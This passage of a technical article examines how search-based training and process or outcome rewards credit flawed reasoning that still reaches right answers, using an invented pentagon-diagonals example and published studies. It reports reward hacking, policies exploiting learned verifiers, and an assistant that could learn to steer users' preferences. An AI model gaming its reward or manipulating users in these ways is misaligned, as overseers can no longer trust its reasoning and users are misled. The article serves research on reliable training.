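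These results come from older 7-billion-parameter models and weak verifiers, so a better verifier should lose fewer right answers. Yu and colleagues also called a partial solution valid if any of 4 or 16 rollouts from it reached the right answer, which counts a solution that opens with step B as valid. Their experiment therefore measures how many right answers the pruning lost, but some of those answers may have relied on bad reasoning.

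### Checking only the winners

A developer can instead let the search finish and check only the solutions with correct answers. This needs far fewer checks, and the checker has the full context for each step. A false alarm removes one solution instead of a whole branch.

As a made-up example, suppose a search produces 100 winning paths, 30 of which are flawed. A checker catches 80% of the flawed paths and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones.

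| | Flawed | Sound | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Rejected | 24 | 7 | |
| Kept | 6 | 63 | 8.7% |

In general, if f is the flawed share at the start, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the flawed share that remains is

f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − a)].

A detection rate of 80% is optimistic for flawed solutions with right answers. In Sun and colleagues' tests, nine reasoning models caught between about 25% and 83% of them. At 25%, with everything else unchanged, the check would reduce the share of flawed solutions only from 30% to 26%.

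The share of winning paths that are flawed before checking matters just as much. Suppose 1,000 rollouts on a very hard problem produce 2 sound winning paths and 50 flawed ones. The same checker, which detects 80% of flawed paths, would keep on average 10 flawed paths and 1.8 sound ones, so about 85% of the accepted solutions would be flawed. For such problems, a developer may do better to discard every solution than to keep the ones the checker accepts.

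Checking at the end also leaves the search unchanged. In the pentagon tree after 40 visits, step B would get about 900 more visits before step A ("Each of the five vertices is an end of two diagonals") got another. A perfect checker would then reject every one of B's solutions, so nearly all the compute would be wasted.

### Changing the backup

To redirect the search, the check has to affect the numbers that the program passes up the tree. The simplest rule counts a path as a win only if the answer is right and every step passes:

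result = +1 if the answer is right and all steps pass, and −1 otherwise.

Every step on the path still receives the same result, which wrongly penalizes valid steps before the first error. In the illustration, suppose 4 of the 12 right answers after step A come from rollouts that later switch to B's rule. Step A is true, but under the new scoring rule those four rollouts count against it.

The alternative is to withhold credit only from the error onward. If the answer is right and the first error is at step e, steps before e receive +1, while step e and everything after it receive −1. A path with a wrong answer gives −1 to every step, as before. With a perfect checker and 20 rollouts from each opening step, the averages are:

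| Rule | A (valid) | B (invalid) | C (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| The answer is right and every step passes | −0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Credit withheld from the first error onward | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |

Both new rules put A ahead of B, so the next visit goes to A. The stricter rule's penalty on A doesn't change the ranking here, but it grows with the length of the solution. If ten more steps follow an early valid step, and each has a 10% chance of a flaw that leaves the answer correct, only about 35% of the right answers will count as wins for that step. An early step in a long solution could then score poorly only because the policy makes mistakes in later steps.

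Withholding credit from the error onward avoids this, but it needs a checker that can find the error. The judges on Hard2Verify were much better at deciding whether a solution had an error than at locating it. GPT-5, for example, scored 89.5 on the first task and 69.7 on the second. Placing the error too late leaves the invalid step with credit, while placing it too early takes credit from valid steps.

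This rule also gives the steps before the error credit for a right answer that the solution reached through flawed reasoning. A more cautious version would leave the flawed winning path out of their counts, which would give A 8 wins and 8 losses, for an average of 0. The rule also gives −1 to a later step that corrects the error, so a developer who wants to keep good corrections would need a separate verdict on each later step.

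Applying the same rule to wrong answers would keep a slip at the end from counting against A, but it would also give a true but useless step a perfect average, since every path would give +1 to the steps before its first error. The average would then measure only validity, and the search couldn't use it to favor steps that lead to an answer. It therefore helps to store two numbers, one for whether the step passes the check and one for how often sound solutions follow it.

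### Combining step scores with values

A PRM gives each step a score, so the developer has to decide how to combine the scores. When Jia and colleagues compared PRMs, they used the product for some and the minimum for others. The choice matters for long solutions. If all 20 steps score 0.97, the product is 0.54 and the minimum is 0.97, so a pass mark of 0.6 would reject the solution using the product and accept it using the minimum.

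Wei and colleagues list a weakest-link backup, which takes the minimum, mainly for systems that look up facts and combine them. They also describe a system called AlphaLLM that adds three signals:

Q = β₁ × value + β₂ × step score + β₃ × outcome score,

where the β's are weights. A sum allows a good outcome to make up for a bad step. Suppose that all three weights are one third and a PRM gives step B a score of only 0.1. With a value of 0.95 and a right answer, B still gets (0.95 + 0.1 + 1)/3, or 0.68. Step A, with a value of 0.6, a step score of 0.95 and a rollout that forgets to halve, gets 0.52. A rule that requires every step to pass doesn't allow this kind of compensation.

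Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, combine correctness with progress in a single value. They start with v₀ = 0 and update it after each step:

v_k = max(v_{k−1} + w_k, 0), where w_k = (1 − v_{k−1})(1 − 2r_k) / (m_k + 1).

Here r_k is 0 if step k counts as correct and 1 if it counts as wrong, and m_k is the smallest number of further steps needed to reach the right answer. In a correct three-step solution, the value rises from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1. In the paper's worked example, a mistake at the third step lowers it from 0.67 to 0.50.

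They train one model to predict this value for any prefix, and the search then works as follows:

1. The program goes down the tree, choosing at each node the child with the highest value plus an exploration bonus.
2. If the value of the node it reaches is at least 0.9, the program returns that solution.
3. Otherwise the policy proposes new steps and the value model scores them.
4. The program explores a few steps beyond the best candidate and mixes the highest value it finds there into that candidate's own.
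5. Each node above then takes the average of its children's values, weighted by their visits.

The backup therefore passes predictions of step quality up the tree instead of wins and losses. But the value model's training labels still come mostly from final answers. Under the usual hard label, a step counts as correct after a search if any path from it in the tree reaches the right answer.

The progress term can even favour a false shortcut. In the illustration, suppose B needs one more step to reach 5, A needs two and C needs three. If the tree contains all these paths, all three steps count as correct, with values of 1/2 for B, 1/3 for A and 1/4 for C. B ranks highest because its mistake shortens the solution.

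The same formula would work with a reliable step check in place of the hard label. B and C would both have r = 1 and a value of 0, while A would keep its 1/3. Part of the team's first training set was closer to this. For 11,554 science questions, they assumed that the steps of a reference solution were correct and that alternative steps from a much weaker model were wrong. With these labels, a shortcut like B would get no credit for reaching the answer, but some valid alternatives would get negative labels.

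After repeated training, the search reached 48.5% accuracy on MATH, compared with 42.5% for taking the most common answer with the same token budget. Accuracy here measures only final answers, so it can't show whether the solutions had fewer flawed steps.

### When the search finds the checker's mistakes

The 8.7% estimate assumed that the checker is run on an ordinary sample of winning paths. Once the checker's verdicts affect the backup, the search keeps returning to steps the checker has already accepted. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts step B. B's average stays at 0.9 and B gets nearly all the later visits, just as it did without a judge. More rollouts don't help, because the judge will probably make the same mistake on the same sentence.

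A checker that catches 80% of false rules may therefore work well on four problems out of five and fail completely on the fifth. On the fifth, the search will collect many solutions that depend on the rule the checker missed. If a developer then trains the policy on those solutions, the policy will propose the rule more often in the next round.

Yu and colleagues found signs of this effect in a single selection step. They gave the verifier up to 256 candidates for the first step and measured how often it kept at least one that could lead to the right answer. With more candidates, more problems had at least one such candidate, but the verifier's success rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. A larger pool also contains more bad candidates with scores that are too high, and the program picks the candidates with the highest scores.

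Training against a checker can also hide the problem. Shao and colleagues found that their model wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but they graded the proofs with the final version of the verifier they had developed to train that model. Some of the model's advantage may come from being trained to produce what this verifier rewards. The competition results are stronger evidence because human experts graded them.

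One defence is to keep a second checker out of the search and use it only on the solutions that survive. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the 6 flawed paths fall to 1.2 and the 63 sound ones to about 57, so the flawed share drops from 8.7% to 2.1%. But if it misses the same errors as the first, it removes none of the 6. A different kind of check, such as applying the solution's rule to a hexagon, is therefore a stronger safeguard than another model from the same family.

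The verifier can also keep learning. As their proof writer improved, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it reported. A proof received a low score only if enough analyses reported a confirmed fault, and a perfect score only if none did. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and the team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks. With this method, the verifier can train on faults that it finds only occasionally. However, if it misses a proof's faults in every attempt, the proof gets a perfect score and the next verifier learns to accept it.

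## Training on the data and judging the result

The effect of false credit on a trained model depends on the training method. Some methods train the model to imitate whole solutions, while others use the search's values to raise or lower the probability of individual steps.

### How false credit reaches the model

The simplest method is imitation, in which the developer keeps the solutions with right answers and trains the policy to make their text more likely. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds of this, each time sampling 96 solutions per problem from the latest policy. When the starting model had been given only five worked examples in its prompt, they discarded each round's solutions before the next, because the early ones contained many reasoning errors they didn't want the model to copy.

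In the invented pentagon problem, suppose the policy starts half its solutions with step A ("Each of the five vertices is an end of two diagonals") and half with step B ("A polygon has as many diagonals as sides"). A leads to the right answer 60% of the time and B 95% of the time, so 61% of the solutions the developer keeps start with B. If the policy reproduced the kept mix after each round of training and the success rates didn't change, B's share would reach 91% after five rounds. In practice the rise would be slower, because every kept solution that starts with A also halves the count, so the policy would learn to halve more reliably. Data from a UCT search would be much worse from the start, since nearly all the later visits go to B.

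Preference pairs can do more damage. In step-level preference training, the policy sees two possible next steps after the same prefix and minimises

−log σ(β [log π(preferred step) − log π(rejected step)]),

where π gives the policy's probability for each step, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the push. Imitation of B's solutions merely leaves A out, but a pair with B as the preferred step and A as the rejected one pushes A's probability down directly.

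*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) tested this kind of training on seven open models, using about 10,000 pairs that contrast a solution's first wrong step with a correct one. Average accuracy over four benchmarks changed by −0.1 to +4.8 points, and by less than 2 points for six of the models. A second stage added pairs whose prefix already ends in a wrong step, to train the policy to correct the error rather than continue from it. With both stages, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 5.2 points. These second-stage pairs could teach a policy to recover from step C ("Each vertex is an end of three diagonals"), but they can't teach it to correct step B unless someone has marked B as wrong.

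A developer can also train a PRM on the search's labels and use its scores as rewards. An error may then be rewarded on problems other than the one where it earned credit. An answer check rejects B's rule on a hexagon, but a PRM that has learned to score the rule highly may still reward it there. *VeriGate* (2026) adds step-level supervision but keeps the answer check, on the grounds that PRMs can be biased, badly calibrated and open to exploitation by the policy. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) points out another problem, that PRMs built from an earlier tree search stay fixed while the policy changes.

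### Rewards taken directly from a tree

Some recent methods avoid a separate PRM by building a new tree from the current policy at every training step. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, found that ordinary MCTS solved fewer problems than independent sampling for the same compute. Their method instead writes several complete solutions, finds the tokens where the policy was least certain, and starts new branches there. The value V of a step is the share of right answers among all the finished solutions below it, and its reward is

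R(s) = [V(s) − V(root)] + [V(s) − V(parent)].

The first bracket compares the step with the policy's average on the problem, and the second compares it with the point just before the step. An early step appears in many solutions, so the program divides the step's reward by the square root of the number of solutions that contain it.

With 20 rollouts from each opening step, V is 0.6 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.775 for the root. Because the root is also the parent of both steps, A's reward before the division is 2 × (0.6 − 0.775) = −0.35, and B's is +0.35. Training therefore discourages A, the valid step, and encourages B, the invalid one.

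The same formula works well for the next step. After A, halving the count always leads to 5, so halving gets a reward of 0.225 + 0.4 = 0.625, while stopping at 10 gets −1.375. The policy therefore learns to halve after A while also learning to avoid A. If it learns the halving step quickly enough, A's success rate passes B's and the rewards of the two opening steps change sign.

With Qwen-2.5-14B, TreeRL raised average accuracy on six mathematics and coding benchmarks to 44.5%, compared with 41.6% for training on independent solutions. The two methods generated a similar amount of text, but TreeRL used more compute for training because it trained on 30 overlapping solutions per problem instead of 16. Hou and colleagues call rewards from the current policy's own trees inherently resistant to reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. These rewards involve no learned scorer to exploit,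 but B still earns its reward by leading to the right answer.

Related methods differ mainly in what they branch on. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes each node a complete action by an agent, such as a model using a search tool, and turns the differences between sibling branches into step-level signals. This method gets about 1.5 times as many samples from the same budget. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes BFS-PO, which conditions each new branch on the shortest correct solution so far to make reasoning more concise. In the pentagon example, the shortest solution with the right answer is probably B's. The survey describes tree search inside reinforcement learning as still largely open, so there is little evidence yet on how these methods affect the validity of steps.

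### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) rewards a step for changing the chance of success. It uses a second model, the prover, to measure the change:

reward = policy's success rate after the step + w × (prover's success rate after the step − prover's success rate before it),

where w is a weight. The prover should not be the policy itself. The policy's success rate before the step is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it doesn't change which candidates training favours, and the extra term adds nothing to an ordinary outcome reward. A prover that can succeed from anywhere is no help either, because its success rate never changes.

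A suitable prover can identify some bad steps. If it usually solves the pentagon problem but often fails after C, C gets a negative progress score. B is harder to penalise, because a prover answers 5 whether it accepts the rule or rejects it and recounts. If the prover succeeds 95% of the time from the bare problem and after either A or B, both steps get a progress score of 0, and B keeps the lead it had from the policy's own success rates.

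### The case for rewarding only answers

For a developer who wants right answers, a step's value is the right thing to measure, because a search has to favor the partial solutions most likely to end in a correct answer. Both *Math-Shepherd* and AlphaMath improved answer accuracy with values based on final answers. The labels also require very little human writing. Uesato and colleagues needed one to four tokens of human-provided text per question for outcome supervision, compared with hundreds for a worked solution.

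A more ambitious argument holds that rewarding answers also improves the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make it for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm. For each problem, the policy writes a group of solutions, each of which gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then computes

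advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Let α be the chance that a solution with valid reasoning has the right answer, and β the same chance for a solution with invalid reasoning. The argument requires that

α > β.

If a share p of the solutions are valid, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting this from α and from β gives the expected advantages in a large group, with S as the standard deviation:

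valid reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / S

invalid reasoning: −p(α − β) / S.

When α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that training steadily raises the share of valid solutions. They expect α to exceed β because pretraining gives models a strong tendency to reason logically.

### What steps A and B do to the condition

The pentagon example violates the condition if we apply it to opening steps. The valid step A succeeds 60% of the time and the invalid step B 95%, so α is less than β and both signs reverse.

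Wen and colleagues, however, define validity for whole solutions, which must be both accurate and complete. A solution that opens with A and forgets to halve is therefore invalid too. If the policy opens equally often with A and B, the average advantages are:

| Solution | Share of all solutions | Valid? | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with A and halves | 30% | Yes | 100% | +0.54 |
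| Opens with A and forgets to halve | 20% | No | 0% | −1.86 |
| Opens with B | 50% | No | 95% | +0.42 |

Now α is 1 and β is about 0.68, so the condition holds, and invalid solutions have a negative average advantage (−0.23). But this average is negative only because it includes the solutions that omit the halving. Solutions that open with B have a positive advantage. Solutions that open with A have an average advantage of −0.42, so the update makes A less likely, even though every valid solution begins with it. A condition on averages over whole solutions therefore doesn't prevent the update from making a valid step less likely.

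A varied set of problems would help. If the training set is split equally among polygons with four to ten sides, B's rule gives the right answer for only one of the seven types, the pentagon, and its success rate falls to about 14%, ignoring any repairs. Training would then mostly discourage the rule, though the policy could still learn to use it only for pentagons.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail. A bias from pretraining may lead a model to the right answer by coincidence, and training may then reinforce that bias. They suggest human feedback or guidance from another model's solutions as possible remedies.

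They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model trained on final answers. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K solutions has the right answer. The original model caught up with the trained one on this measure as K grew. Their stricter measure also requires valid reasoning, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter model that reads each solution several times. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems for every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

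This is evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning on average, but it depends on a small judge model. Taşaltı and colleagues found that model judges can accept solutions with an altered number about as often as the originals. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time after 180 steps, but the judge still rated the reasoning behind a substantial share of those correct answers as flawed.

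### Why DeepSeek set aside step rewards and tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model trained largely on the correctness of its answers, lists both PRMs and MCTS among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons against PRMs:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
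- A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra compute and complicates the process.

The tree search had far more possible continuations to explore than a search in chess, so the team capped the branches at each node, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. It also relied on a value model to guide every step, and the team had difficulty training one that kept improving.

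These reasons are practical, and none implies that a right answer comes from valid reasoning. The report also says that PRMs were useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, and that the failures it describes don't rule out either approach. Later work weakens the third reason. Shao and colleagues trained a proof writer against a learned verifier, and human experts gave the resulting system high marks on competition problems. They scored whole proofs, so they didn't have to define a step, but they had to keep retraining the verifier, as the DeepSeek report would predict.

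### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues' experiment on grade-school problems remains one of the clearest comparisons of the two kinds of training. The table adds several of their other models to the two already described. The team took the most common answer for the first three rows and used a reward model trained only on final answers to help choose among 96 solutions for the last three.

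| Training | Wrong final answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Human-written solutions, then own solutions with right answers | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Own solutions with right answers, plus reward model for choosing | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written solutions, plus reward model for choosing | 14.8 | 4.4 |
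| Own solutions that the reward model scored highest, plus reward model for choosing | 13.8 | 5.5 |

In one flawed solution, the first model works on a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. It correctly finds that he uses 12 masks in two days, but it also writes that "there are 2 days in a day". Further training on right answers made the second model more accurate but did not improve its reasoning. Flawed solutions rose slightly, though the rise could be due to chance.

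The last row complicates the case against outcome supervision. The model used no human-written solutions beyond the five in its prompt, and its reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its rate of flawed reasoning was less than half that of the model in the fourth row. Uesato and colleagues think the reward model learned to recognise correct steps because this was easier than working out the answer. Both rates are uncertain. Depending on how many raters had to object, the fourth row's rate ranges from 2.1% to 22.8% and the last row's from 2.6% to 8.4%. The result may not hold for harder problems, where the Qwen team's PRM trained on rollouts missed most flawed solutions with right answers.

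### Training with a marking scheme

Mang and colleagues tested a reward for the whole solution. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The rubrics had to accept any valid method and penalise the flaws in the team's classification, for example by requiring a check before dividing by a variable. Gemini then used the rubrics to score sample solutions, and the team trained a small reward model, based on Qwen3-4B, to reproduce the scores. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, rewarding one by rubric score and the other only for correct answers. All other settings were the same.

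| Result | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a right answer in 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| The same, but the solution must also pass Gemini's check | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Unexplained jumps to the right result ("miracle steps") | 175 | 50 |
| Flawed solutions among right answers, by human marks | 152 of 403 (38%) | 153 of 457 (33%) |

The increase from 26.7% to 62.6% means that about 19 of the 30 problems had at least one verified solution, up from about 8. An obvious objection is that the grader resembles the reward, since Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for the reward model and judged the results. For the final check, Gemini used a list of the six error types instead of the rubrics, but the team had designed the rubrics around that same list.

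The team had people mark 859 solutions with correct answers to check whether Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model. Gemini agreed with them on 88.4% of that model's solutions and 87.9% of the answer-trained model's. It wrongly passed 1 of the rubric-trained model's 153 flawed solutions and 8 of the answer-trained model's 152, so any bias seems to favour the answer-trained model. Such mistakes matter more with 1,024 attempts. If a model writes 20 flawed solutions with the right answer to a problem, and the judge independently passes each with a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The gain on AIME is therefore unlikely to come just from a bias in Gemini towards its own style, although people checked solutions from a smaller test and not the full set of attempts.

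The human marks also show a smaller change than the headline figure. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell by only about four points, which could be chance. But with four attempts per problem for both models, the number of right answers with sound reasoning rose from 251 to 304. The rubric-trained model seems to solve more problems properly, though about a third of its right answers still have flawed reasoning.

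The 71% drop in miracle steps calls for similar caution because Mang and colleagues left out solutions that Gemini had given a perfect rubric score. The rubric-trained model learned to earn high rubric scores, so the count probably excludes more of its solutions, and some of those may contain miracle steps that the rubric missed. Another kind of flaw, errors that don't affect the answer, rose from 67 to 118 as the solutions grew longer.

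It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rubrics and how much from using a strong model as a teacher. To separate the two, the team would have to let Gemini score solutions without a rubric, which they considered too expensive. They estimate that scoring every step would take about 200 calls per problem, compared with one call to write a rubric.

*PAPO* (2026) combines a rubric-based reward with the usual reward for correct answers, and compares the resulting model with one trained on the answer reward alone. On OlympiadBench problems that both models solved, 47.7% of the PAPO model's solutions included an explicit check of the answer, compared with 22.7% of the other model's. The check is usually to substitute the answer back into the problem. This is useful, but it tests the answer, not the derivation, so a model that reached a correct answer by a false rule would pass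 its own check.

### Choosing a measure

Answer accuracy is enough when someone can easily check the answer and doesn't need the explanation. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists. Factoring a large number is an example, because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them.

Verified accuracy is better when the solution itself is the product, as in teaching or proof writing. The judge should differ from the model that supplied the reward, and people should grade a sample of solutions from each trained model. The number of attempts scored should also match the intended use. How often 1,024 attempts include at least one sound solution is useful to a developer who has a good way to find that solution, but a student who reads only one solution needs to know how often a single attempt is sound.

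A developer who wants a model that can solve new problems has to test it on new or altered ones, because better reasoning on familiar problems doesn't guarantee better results on unfamiliar ones. When Uesato and colleagues tried their models on pre-algebra problems from another benchmark, all of them got between 60% and 70% wrong, with no noticeable difference between outcome and process supervision.

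To oversee a model, people need to be able to follow its reasoning and object to it. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that is rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction and may learn to influence them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead reward each action on its own merits, later changes in the users' preferences don't affect its reward, so the assistant has no incentive to cause those changes.

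Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model's written reasoning was enough to determine its answer. They removed the stated answer from the reasoning and asked a second model to work it out from what remained, once with the original question and once without it. If both attempts gave the same answer, the reasoning counted as sufficient. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with rewards for right answers, sufficiency fell on 17 of them. Training on written reasoning also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning reflects the model's own computation. On 19 of the tasks, the model's answers came to depend less on what it had written.

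On eight of the hardest cases, sufficiency ended below 0.1 with outcome rewards alone, but at about 0.65 when the model was first trained on 64 explanations by a stronger model. Adding sufficiency to the reward also improved it without lowering accuracy.

Reasoning can be sufficient to reach an answer and still be false. For example, "A polygon has as many diagonals as sides, and this one has five sides" is enough for a second model to answer 5 without seeing the question. But the rule is written out, so a reader can test it on a hexagon and reject it, which they couldn't do if the model had written only the answer.
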